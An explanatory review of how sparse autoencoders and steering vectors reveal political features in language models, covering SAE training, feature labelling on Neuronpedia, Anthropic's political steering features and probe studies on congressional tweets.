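# Sparse autoencoder features for partisan and contested political content in language models

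## How sparse autoencoders find features, and what political features could mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It splits that activity into a very large number of components, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a bridge, a bug in a computer program or a prime minister. Some respond to politics, including parties, politicians, ideologies and disputed issues such as abortion and immigration.

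Researchers study political features to learn how a model represents political content, which its answers alone do not show, and to test whether turning a feature up or down changes the politics of the text the model writes. Both uses depend on what the feature tracks. One feature might fire on every mention of abortion and another only on arguments against it, yet both could be labeled "abortion". Few studies address politics directly, and most of those use small open models and US politics.

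### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, all layers share one running activation called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back to it. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point (or an arrow) in 4,096-dimensional space.

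The usual account of how models represent concepts in that space rests on two hypotheses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out both before applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space. The superposition hypothesis adds that models represent more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

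A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, but for enormously more at nearly right angles, so a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Because the angles are not exact, a reading along one direction picks up a little of all the others. This interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once, which is mostly true of ordinary text. A paragraph about the minimum wage, for example, seldom involves suspension bridges or immunology. An SAE relies on the same sparsity when it looks for a way to write each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many.

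### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule

Call the activation x. The encoder gives every feature i a number:

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + tᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, as long as x, and the dot product measures how far x points along it. The learned offset tᵢ acts as a threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The number aᵢ is the feature's activation, or how strongly it fires. The decoder then rebuilds the model's activation from those numbers:

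x̂ = b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the direction that feature i adds when it fires. The decoder bias b is the same for every input, and the rebuilt x̂ never matches x exactly. Writing ε for the reconstruction error gives the full decomposition:

x = b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + ε

An SAE's decoder bias can carry a partisan lean because it is close to the average activation of the text on which the SAE trained. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, trained a dictionary (the full set of features that one SAE learns) on tweets by members of Congress, and points out that its bias inherits the average partisan position of those tweets. The SAE then adds this bias when it reconstructs the activations for any prompt, including one about cooking a steak.

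An SAE also needs a reason to use few features. The older method adds a penalty to the training objective, which in the version of Templeton and colleagues is:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activity, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because otherwise the SAE could lower it without becoming sparser, by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate.

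L1 is only a proxy for the number of active features, and it pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed replacing it with TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the training objective reduces to ‖x − x̂‖². At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the advantage grew with dictionary size.

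The choice between L1 and TopK mattered in *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which first trained L1 dictionaries of 32,768 features on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for congressional tweets. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations well, but more than 27,000 features fired on the average activation, too many to interpret. Switching to TopK with k = 64 fixed this. However, TopK assigns 64 features to every activation, whether it comes from a dense policy argument or from Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", so some of the weaker features may be active only because the method requires 64.

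Dictionaries miss some of the information in a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term ε. Gao and colleagues ran a harsher test by replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A political stance, or the part of it that drives the output, could lie in the error term, where no feature would show it.

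Dictionaries also omit some of what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text and how many features the dictionary has. Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The lack of a feature for a minor party is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about it, and a single "immigration" feature might split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

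### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how strongly the feature fires on each token, and collects the passages with the highest values. A person or, more often, another language model then writes a short description of what those passages have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the collecting step MaxAct. The examples displayed for Claude 3 Sonnet's features came from each feature's top 20 texts. One feature's examples include an obituary line for Margaret Thatcher, a question about why working-class people voted for her, and a memory of her entering Downing Street, so "Margaret Thatcher" is the obvious label.

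The procedure labels a feature using only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues found that their features were less specific at weaker activations. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The label also depends on which text is searched. Templeton and colleagues searched public web collections that contained none of the dialogues Anthropic uses to fine-tune Claude, so a feature that matters mainly in conversation could get a misleading name.

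A second family of methods interprets a feature by the words its decoder direction makes more likely. The two approaches can disagree about the same feature. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features which closely reflect the input seldom have a clear effect on the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of social and political bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, acknowledges a further difficulty for political features, which is that automatic labels capture the topic of the activating texts but need not indicate the direction of the feature's effect. A feature labelled for discrimination may affect discrimination in the output, but the label may not show whether turning the feature up will produce more or less of it. Labels fail in other ways too, but this problem alone means that a label can't be taken as evidence of a stance.

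### Three ways to change a feature

Feature steering means changing a feature while the model generates text. There are three basic interventions.

- **Clamping** holds the feature at a chosen value c, whatever the input: x′ = x + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ
- **Additive steering** adds the same amount α everywhere: x′ = x + αdᵢ
- **Ablation** sets the feature to zero: x′ = x − aᵢdᵢ

The clamping formula follows from the decomposition. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, replace aᵢ with c inside the reconstruction, and leave the error unchanged. The other terms cancel, so the net change is (c − aᵢ) times the decoder direction. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the same operation formally and treat the error term as optional, though they include it in their own experiments. Without it, the model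 continues from x̂ instead of x, so any change in its output mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of imperfect reconstruction.

Suppose a feature has activation 2 on some token and a researcher clamps it to 10. The clamp adds 8 times the decoder direction. On the next token the feature's activation is 0, so the same clamp adds 10 times the direction. If the activation is 14 on a third token, the clamp subtracts 4 times the direction, so an intervention meant to strengthen the feature weakens it where it was strongest. Additive steering with α = 8 adds 8 times the direction on every token, so it matches the clamp only on the first. It would raise the activation to 8 on the second token and 22 on the third.

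All of these interventions are loosely called clamping, but the political experiments mostly describe adding a constant. Tam scales the decoder direction to length one and adds α times that direction at layer 18, with α between −6 and 6. Anthropic's method is less clear. Its study of bias describes "adding a constant in the direction of that feature" and calls the approach additive, but refers readers for the precise details to Templeton and colleagues, who use clamping. The two methods have the same effect where the feature is inactive, because clamping it to c then adds exactly c times the direction. They differ on text that activates the feature, such as text about abortion for an abortion feature. There, clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation, while adding zero changes nothing.

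*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compares additive steering with clamping on general, non-political concepts. Additive steering scored 0.165 on average, and clamping scored about 0.09. A variant of clamping that raises a feature to the target value but never lowers it did no better than ordinary clamping, so the gap is probably not mainly due to clamping reducing activations that were already above the target.

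Steering strength is also hard to compare across studies because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the feature's highest activation on their training text, mostly from −10 to 10. At 100 times the maximum, the model tends to repeat one token forever. Arad and colleagues add multiples of the largest activation that any feature shows on the prompt. Tam's α is an absolute distance in activation space. A strength of 5 therefore means something different in each study, and a feature that appears to have no effect in one may have been steered more weakly there.

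### Dense steering vectors

Researchers can steer a model without a dictionary by using a dense steering vector, which is a direction computed from labelled examples. The simplest method, called the mean difference, averages the activations for each of two sets of text and subtracts one average from the other.

v = mean(x for Republican text) − mean(x for Democratic text)

The other common recipe trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads party from the activation. A logistic regression probe estimates

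P(Republican) = σ(w · x + k)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and k is a learned constant. Training finds the weights w that best separate the two parties, and w then serves as the direction. With either recipe the intervention is the additive one again, x′ = x + αv or x′ = x + αw. Only the origin of the direction has changed. An SAE finds its directions without labels, though someone must still choose which feature to steer. A dense vector requires labels from the start and blends everything that distinguishes the two sets, including vocabulary, favourite issues and tone.

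The mean difference and the probe can give quite different directions from the same data. Tam computed both at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 190,491 tweets from members of Congress, and compared them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The mean difference reached 0.715, while the probe reached 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out from training. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension. Tam may be right, but the gap doesn't establish this, because the probe also uses a single direction. It can score higher by adjusting for how activations vary within each party, which the mean difference ignores. A direction that separates tweets well may also steer the model poorly, because the model may not use that direction when it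 writes tweets.

Ablation has a dense version as well. With ŵ for the probe direction scaled to length one, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · ŵ)ŵ

Projecting a direction out of an activation removes the activation's entire component along it, regardless of which features contributed. Ablating one feature removes only that feature's contribution, and others with similar decoder directions still shift the activation in much the same way. A null result from ablating a single feature is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a null result from removing a whole direction.

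### What a political feature could track

The label "political feature" covers at least five different things. The sentences in this table are invented, one for each.

| The feature tracks | A sentence that activates it | A change that should silence it |
|---|---|---|
| An issue | "The Senate will debate the abortion bill on Tuesday." | Make it a farm bill |
| A stance on one issue | "Abortion should be legal in every state." | Change "legal" to "illegal" |
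| An ideology across issues | "Taxes are too high, gun laws are too strict, and Washington should leave schools alone." | Reverse all three opinions |
| A party or person | "Margaret Thatcher entered Downing Street in 1979." | Name someone else |
| A register (the style of a text) | "The committee requests (a) all records of the withdrawal and (b) the date of each decision." | Ask for the same things casually |

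The third column matters more than the second. "Abortion should be legal in every state" would activate both an issue feature and a stance feature, and the only way to tell them apart is to compare it with a sentence that takes the opposite stance on the same issue. An ideology feature must also respond to the same side on taxes, guns and schools, including in sentences that never name the ideology.

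Feature labels often don't show whether a feature represents a political stance or only a topic. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists the 29 features that Anthropic steered in Claude 3 Sonnet. Feature 25929790 has the description "Pro-life, anti-abortion", which sounds like a stance, but news reports about the pro-life movement might activate it just as well. Feature 24676708 fires for the concept of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which also appears in an economist's rebuttal of that claim. Feature 27089503 fires on mentions of left-wing, progressive or liberal politics. A conservative column attacking progressives also mentions them, so as described this feature tracks ideology as a topic, not a point of view. Two more features have the label "republicanism", which could mean the US party or the much older doctrine of government without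 a king.

Data on who wrote a text do not settle the question either. They yield a partisan association, a statistical link between a feature and one party's text, but any of the five can produce one. A party may talk more about certain issues, name certain people more often or prefer a certain format. Tam found a clear case of a format preference in feature 32143 of the congressional dictionary. Among its top tweets, 18 were Republican and 2 Democratic. The tweets covered subjects including the January 6 investigation, Chinese military spending, election reform, Hamas and fentanyl. They shared numbered items, lettered sub-points, cited statistics and a formal investigative tone, and Tam concluded that the feature encodes a register.

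Features with recognisable political content are harder to interpret. The top thirty tweets for feature 9036 of the same dictionary are all Republican. One of Tam's two papers describes the feature as anti-Biden attack rhetoric, and the other as rhetoric against the administration on the tax service, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy. The first description suggests hostility to a person, the second a set of positions across issues. For feature 19268, whose top tweets are Democratic, one paper describes an ideology, progressive legislative advocacy, and the other an issue, voting rights and democracy framing. The same researcher read the top texts both times, and they fit both descriptions.

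## What public feature atlases list under politics

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, gathers feature dictionaries from Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Fudan University and many smaller groups, and gives each feature its own page. Anyone can search 50 million features and other directions there, and entries for Donald Trump, the Republican Party, abortion and undocumented immigrants are easy to find. Most political features seem to track a topic or even a single word, and very few seem to represent a stance.

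### The dictionaries

Many of the political entries belong to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by current standards. Joseph Bloom trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of its residual stream layers. The feature pages for this model often carry labels generated by two language models, which makes them useful for checking how far labels agree.

Larger collections followed. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of the 27B version. It mainly covers base models, which have only been pre-trained, but includes a set for the 9B Instruct model, which was further trained to follow instructions. *Llama Scope*, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, covers the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

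Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extends the work to Gemma 3, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 1 million features according to the model card, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Alibaba models, six of them base models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 Instruct models using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. FineWeb-Edu probably contains less partisan argument than the web as a whole, so these SAEs may have fewer features for such argument.

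The collections also differ in their sparsity rule. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK with 50 or 100 active features, so its weaker features need the same caution as those in Tam's congressional dictionary. *Gemma Scope* uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds that feature's learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

### What a feature page shows

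A page such as GPT-2 Small's 1-res-jb/13098 gives the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. "1-res-jb" means Bloom's dictionary for the residual stream as it enters layer 1, the model's second layer. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the page has one or more labels, some statistics, two lists of tokens and the texts that activate the feature most. A language model scores some labels out of 100, but many have no score, including the label of a Gemma 3 feature for fascism.

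The token lists describe the feature's direct effect on the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The positive logits are the tokens whose scores the feature's decoder direction raises most. This calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it is only a rough guide for features in early layers. The lists can still reveal a lot about the input, because a feature that fires on one word often promotes the words that usually come next.

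Density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. The GPT-2 pages list density with a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The Gemma 3 pages use conversations between people and chatbots. Labels for party features are therefore based on what people discuss with chatbots for Gemma 3, and on news articles, blogs and other pages people linked to for GPT-2.

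The labels come from different methods as well as different models. In a common older method, the labelling model receives tokens, each paired with the feature's activation on it. In a newer one, which Neuronpedia describes on its *np_acts-logits-general* page, the labelling model receives 24 tokens around each peak activation, along with the top logits. Twenty-four tokens is about one sentence, which is often too little to tell whether a writer holds an opinion or is reporting someone else's.

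Neuronpedia users can also enter their own text to see where a feature fires. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* gives the reason for this option, warning that the top texts alone "can be misleading".

### One feature, two labels

A feature's label can depend heavily on the model that writes it. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled feature 13098 "mentions of political ideology", while GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to liberal ideology or related concepts". Both models used the older method, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves. The first label is broad enough to cover communism and conservatism, while the second covers only one side of American politics.

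The positive logits suggest neither is right. The top token is "liberal", followed by "arts", "democracies", "democr", another form of "liberal", and "enclave". The list also includes, further down, "elites" and "bast", the beginning of "bastion". Almost all of these words follow "liberal" in ordinary writing, as in liberal arts, liberal democracies, liberal enclave and liberal elites. The simplest reading is that the feature tracks the word "liberal", including its non-ideological uses. It fires on 0.009% of tokens, or about 280 in a sample of 3.1 million, which is plausible for one fairly uncommon word.

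Eleven more layers run after this point, so the logits are only suggestive. The live test could settle what feature 13098 responds to with three phrases: "conservative ideology", "a liberal arts college" and "a liberal helping of gravy". A feature for political ideology should fire only on the first, a feature for the word "liberal" should fire only on the other two, and a feature for liberal ideology should ignore all three. Anyone who picked 13098 by its second label and turned it up to make GPT-2 more left-wing might get more text about colleges instead.

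GPT-2 Small does have a feature that fits the first label, feature 11531 in the dictionary for the last layer's input. It promotes "ideology", "views", "worldview", "viewpoints" and "stances". Both of its labels refer to political ideologies in general, and it shows no sign of favouring a particular political stance. It fires about 46 times as often as feature 13098.

### Politicians, parties, ideologies and issues

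The table sorts 17 other entries by the kinds set out earlier. A slash separates labels that different models gave to the same feature. "Ideology as a topic" means the feature seems to respond to the names of ideologies. None of the entries gives evidence of a feature that responds to an ideology across issues.

| Model and layer | Feature | Label or labels, shortened | What it seems to track |
|---|---|---|---|
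| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 11925 | Donald Trump and opinions about him / evaluations of Trump | Person |
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 1141 | "Donald Trump" / the name "Donald" | A word |
| Gemma 2 2B, 24 | 15228 | Political figures and their actions / follows "Trump" or "Putin" / "ordered, ordering, blamed, used" | Person (any leader) |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct, 16 | 6510 | Republican Party mentions | Party |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 19 | 71791 | Chinese Communist Party | Party |
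| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 1305 | Left-wing affiliations / left-wing ideologies | A word |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 8663 | Political conservatism / conservative ideologies or groups | Ideology as a topic |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 | 9435 | Liberal and conservative viewpoints | Ideology as a topic |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | 40765 | Progressive and conservative viewpoints | Ideology as a topic |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct, 16 | 120020 | Fascism and fascist concepts | Ideology as a topic |
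| Gemma 2 9B, 9 | 8898 | Abortion and reproductive health | Issue |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 7463 | Abortion and pro-life stances / pro-life and pro-choice ideologies | Issue |
| Gemma 2 27B, 34 | 90409 | Pro-life advocacy / the abortion debate | Issue, perhaps a stance |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | 60756 | Pro-life themes and discussions | Issue, perhaps a stance |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 11191 | Gun control legislation | Issue |
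| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 9358 | Illegal or undocumented individuals / undocumented immigrants | Issue |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 17 | 86960 | Immigration policies and legislation | Issue |

Several of these judgements are based on the label alone. For example, the logits for the Chinese Communist Party feature include "dossier", "snatch" and fragments of code, all with almost the same tiny score, and they are not evidence for or against the label.

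**Politicians.** Feature 11925 fairly clearly tracks one person, Trump. One of its labels refers to "both positive and negative statements" about him, and its top logits include "charisma", which would suit an admirer, and "narcissistic", which would suit a critic. The disagreement over feature 1141 is easier to resolve than most because its dictionary reads the activation before any layer has run, when it contains only the current token and its position. At that point, "Donald" is the same in "Donald Trump" and "Donald Duck", so the feature can't be tracking the full name, and the second label is probably better.

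A feature's density can also show that its label is bad. Another entry has two labels about Trump and related political events, but the feature fires on 6.6% of tokens, or about one in 15. Trump would not account for that much text even in a collection of news from 2016.

The top texts listed for a GPT-2 Small political-party feature mention Theresa May's Conservatives, Labour, the Greens, the GOP and India's BJP. The feature fires mostly just after the party's name, on tokens such as "'s", "is" and "has". A claim that the Republican Party "stole" a seat activates it at 7.83, and a report that the GOP "has a huge lead among the young" activates it at 6.91, so the writer's attitude seems to matter little. A sentence about an undisciplined team and one about the growth of Christianity in China appear near the bottom of the list, at about 1, so at low strength the feature may respond to groups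 of people in general.

A single feature often covers more than one American party. One Gemma Scope entry promotes "Republicans", "Democrats" and even "Whigs", and one from Llama Scope promotes endings such as "-dominated", "-led" and "-controlled", as in "Republican-controlled". A model-written label may still name only one party. One GPT-2 feature has two labels, the first referring to parties and politicians in general and the second to the Republican Party. For another, only the first label singles out Republicans. A search for "Republican" would find both features, though either might respond just as well to Democrats.

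**Ideologies.** A GPT-2 Small feature for "mentions of different ideologies" fires on the word "ideology" regardless of the text's politics. Its top texts include a Marxist passage that calls individualism "the ideology of competition, of capitalism" and a complaint that Obama's policy "endorses the transgender ideology". Its activation is 24.04 on "Conservative ideology", 25.35 on the first three letters of *Ideomancer*, a magazine title, and about 11 on "Ideas" and "Ideally". The feature seems to respond to a family of words and, to some extent, to their spelling.

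Feature 1305 has a similar problem. Both labels describe it as left-wing, but it probably tracks the word "left", since its top logit is "hander" and it also promotes "wing", "flank" and "brain". Other features promote words for opposing camps. In GPT-2 Small's earliest dictionary, a feature for "liberals" also promotes "conservatives" and "socialists", and one for "conservative" promotes "liberal" and "leftist". GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix to read tokens and to score them, so at this stage the lists mostly show which words the model represents as similar. Words for opposing camps have similar representations because they appear in similar sentences.

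Among the features for political issues, feature 90409 is the best candidate for one that represents a stance, but its two labels differ on whether it does. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it "pro-life advocacy", while OpenAI's o4-mini described it as firing on words from the abortion debate, such as "LifeNews", "Gosnell" and "Planned Parenthood". The labels may differ because the models used different methods. Gemini's input included the logits, which contain pro-life vocabulary such as "unborn", "sanctity" and "fetal", while o4-mini's method relies on the activating tokens.

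Both labels could therefore be accurate, with the feature firing on the abortion debate and pushing the output towards pro-life language. But the activating words also lean anti-abortion. LifeNews is an anti-abortion news site, and Kermit Gosnell is a doctor convicted of murder whose case anti-abortion writers often cite. The feature might track the stance or only names that one side uses more. Testing it on a pro-choice article about Gosnell would help distinguish these possibilities.

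Feature 7463, labeled "pro-life stances", is less promising. It promotes "advocates", "rights", "activists" and "movement", most of which follow "pro-choice" as easily as "pro-life", so the label seems to describe only one side of the feature's topic.

Other issue labels are too broad for what the feature does. One GPT-2 entry has labels about gun control and abortion rights, but its top logits are "related", "specific", "centric" and "themed". It appears to fire where a compound such as "gun-related" is about to end, which also happens outside politics. Another has two labels about immigration and promotes "imm" with a score of 4.65, followed by "immer" and "immers". "Immersion" would probably activate it too. A feature labelled for gun rights and legislation promotes "arms", "arm" and "weapons", which suggests that it tracks the word "arms". By contrast, a feature for gun ownership and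 gun control promotes "owners", "rights", "laws" and "violence", a mixture that fits a political issue. But it also promotes "powder" and "smith", so much of the list may just be words that follow "gun".

Labelling an immigration feature involves a political choice of words. For feature 9358, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "illegal or undocumented individuals" and GPT-4o mini wrote "undocumented immigrants". A reader could take the first label as a sign that the feature leans right, but the difference comes from the labelling model's wording. A similar GPT-2 feature promotes both camps' terms, "undocumented" most strongly but also "illegal".

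Labels on the same page are sometimes unrelated. One page has a label about the National Rifle Association and a second about "booleans", the true-or-false values in computer code. The tokens in its logit list, such as "RA", "VE" and "BB", are word endings or abbreviations in capitals. "RA" would complete "NRA", but most of the others have no connection with guns.

### The political features published for Claude 3 Sonnet

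Anthropic's list of October 2024 is much shorter than Neuronpedia and comes from a much more capable model. Of the 29 features that Durmus and colleagues steered, nine concern politics or political balance:

| Category | Feature | Description, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Political ideologies | 27089503 | Mentions of left-wing, progressive or liberal politics |
| Political ideologies | 23172036 | Republicanism and related concepts |
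| Political ideologies | 15901862 | Republican "thought and ideas" |
| Specific issues | 25929790 | The pro-life side, against abortion |
| Specific issues | 24676708 | Immigrants taking jobs from native workers |
| Political neutrality | 18968591 | Independence from parties and neutrality in politics |
| Political neutrality | 15597496 | Neutrality between parties |
| Balanced views | 17537391 | Presenting viewpoints in a balanced way |
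| Balanced views | 18821214 | Several perspectives, with balance between them |

The two republicanism features probably concern the political theory of government without a monarch more than the US party. People are more likely to call the Republican Party's politics "conservatism" than "republicanism", and "thought and ideas" sounds like political philosophy. A labelling model given mostly texts about the party would probably have produced a label naming it, as one did for the Gemma 3 feature labelled "Republican Party mentions". The features could still respond to both subjects, since the descriptions don't rule this out and the category "political ideologies" fits either. If the features do concern the political theory, there is little reason to expect them to move Claude's answers towards the American right.

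The list would then contain no general right-wing feature to match the left-wing one. Nothing on it mentions conservatism or right-wing politics. Both issue features cover positions on the right, one pro-life and the other an argument against immigration, and the list has no pro-choice or pro-immigration counterpart. An experiment with these features can't compare the two sides on equal terms, because it would be comparing a general left-wing ideology with right-wing positions on two issues.

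The absence of a conservatism feature from Anthropic's list for Claude 3 Sonnet more likely reflects which features the researchers picked than the lack of such a feature in the model. The list's feature numbers run as high as 33,172,942, which fits only the 34-million-feature dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that 65% of that dictionary's features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. Even GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 features per layer, has a feature whose labels agree on conservatism.

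The neutrality features are hard to interpret for a different reason. Text can mention non-partisanship without being neutral, as when a politician calls an opponent's inquiry partisan and demands an independent one. A feature for "balanced presentation of viewpoints" might respond to writing that gives both sides, which would make it closer to a register feature, or to writing that recommends giving both sides, which would make it closer to a topic feature.

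### Frequency, missing labels and effects on output

Readers can't tell from an atlas how common political features are. Counting search results for "conservative" would include a Gemma 3 feature labelled "classic, conservative, modern, socialists", whose top logits are mostly foreign words such as the French "Toutefois" and "Cependant" (both meaning "however"). It would miss any feature with a partisan association but no political label, such as the one Tam found for numbered lists and investigative language. The same concept can also appear in the dictionary for every layer, so a total for the whole atlas would count it many times. Templeton and colleagues say that they chose the features they illustrate for their straightforward interpretations, and that these features do not represent their dictionaries as a whole. Readers make a similar selection when they click on labels that sound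 political.

Searching by label also misses features that have no label. In early 2026, Neuronpedia noted on its *Gemma Scope 2* page that label generation was still under way and expected to finish by 26 January. Users can also search without labels by running their own text through a model on Neuronpedia, which lists the features that respond most. A search with matched pairs of opposing arguments could in principle find a stance feature that no label mentions, but a feature that fires on one such argument may not fire on others. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity, their term for how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description.

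The feature pages also don't show how a feature affects a model's political answers. The logits measure its direct effect on the next token, before any changes by later layers. A feature that promotes "unborn" might make a model argue against abortion or use the word in a neutral summary, or it might have no noticeable effect because the rest of the prompt matters more. Neuronpedia has a steering tool for trying this out, but measuring the effect requires a controlled experiment with many prompts and an unsteered model for comparison.

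## Features learned from the tweets of members of Congress

A researcher who knows who wrote each text can look for features that fire mostly on one party's writing, rather than searching an atlas by feature label. Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, did this in two June 2026 papers about Llama 3.1 8B. *The Amplifying Mirror* locates a party signal in the Instruct model and splits it into features, and *The Neutral Mask* compares that model with the base model. Several features had top examples from only one party, but it is much less clear what they track besides party.

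### The party probe

Tam ran 190,491 tweets from between September 2016 and February 2023 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the activation at each tweet's last token, which can carry information from all the words before it. For each of the model's 32 layers, Tam then trained a linear probe to predict the member's party from that activation.

The results are in AUC, the share of pairs of tweets from opposite parties that the probe ranks in the right order. AUC is usually higher than accuracy, the share of tweets that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose half of all tweets reveal the author's party with certainty and the other half reveal nothing. The best possible reader would classify 75% of tweets correctly, getting all of the first half right and half of the second by guessing. The same reader's AUC would be 0.875, because guessing is needed only when both tweets in a pair are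 uninformative, which happens a quarter of the time.

When Tam asked the model for the author's party, its answers were correct for 64.4% of the tweets. Tam contrasts this with the probe's AUC of 0.945 and concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show, while noting that the two numbers measure different things. The probe's accuracy can be roughly estimated from its scores, which average 0.080 for Republican tweets and −0.086 for Democratic ones, with standard deviations of 0.097 and 0.073. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a cutoff at zero would classify about 84% of tweets correctly. That is still well above 64.4%, but the probe was trained on a large set of labelled tweets, while the model's direct answers had no such training.

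The cross-validated AUC, which counts only tweets that the probe did not train on, starts at 0.53 in the earliest layers, passes 0.92 at layer 14, and then rises slowly to 0.945. Tam takes the low early values to mean that the first layers capture little beyond surface word cues. A simpler explanation may be that in the first layers, the activation at the last token contains little information about the rest of the tweet, and many of these tweets end in a web link. Unless Tam removed the links, the early probes received little more than a few random characters. The later rise could then partly reflect attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, gathering information from the tweet's words. A probe trained on plain word counts would show how much of the signal is vocabulary.

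Cross-validation also doesn't stop a probe from learning the habits of individual members. Senator Chuck Grassley writes "wk" for week and "cmte" for committee. If some of his tweets are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can get his party right just by recognising him. Keeping all of a member's tweets in the same set would prevent this.

Tam chose layer 18 for the detailed work because the party signal is stable by then and a change there can still affect later layers. At that layer, the raw probe has a cross-validated AUC of 0.935, and a probe that uses only the dictionary's sparse code reaches 0.911, so the dictionary keeps most of the party signal but not all of it. The gap nearly disappears at the final layer. Tam interprets this to mean that partisanship is first spread over many directions and later gathers in fewer.

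With one activation per tweet, the dictionary has fewer than six training examples for each of its 32,768 features. The average feature still fires on about 370 tweets, because each tweet activates 64 features. Features learned from so little text, all of it from one source, probably describe how members of Congress tweeted in those years better than they describe politics in general.

### The features with the largest coefficients

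Tam fitted a logistic regression to the sparse code and ranked the features by coefficient size to find those most useful for predicting party. Tam then read the thirty tweets that activated each feature most. Five of the top ten features had recognisable political content. The table also includes feature 7612, from the same ten. Where the two papers describe a feature differently, a slash separates the descriptions.

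| Feature | Party of the top 30 tweets | Description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy / attacks on Biden |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy / progressive legislative advocacy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | Republican opposition framing |
| 27872 | 29 Republican, 1 Democratic | Crime and inflation |
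| 12677 | 28 Democratic, 2 Republican | Social justice advocacy on abortion and guns |
| 7612 | Split 16 to 14 | Heated conflict, from both parties |

The label "social justice" fits only the strongest activations of feature 12677, which are what the top thirty texts show. When Tam ran short prompts through the base model, the feature fired on abortion, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Planned Parenthood, but also on a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. It may represent things people want or need in general and respond most strongly to advocacy. Or it may be misfiring, because the dictionary was trained on the Instruct model, whose activations differ from the base model's.

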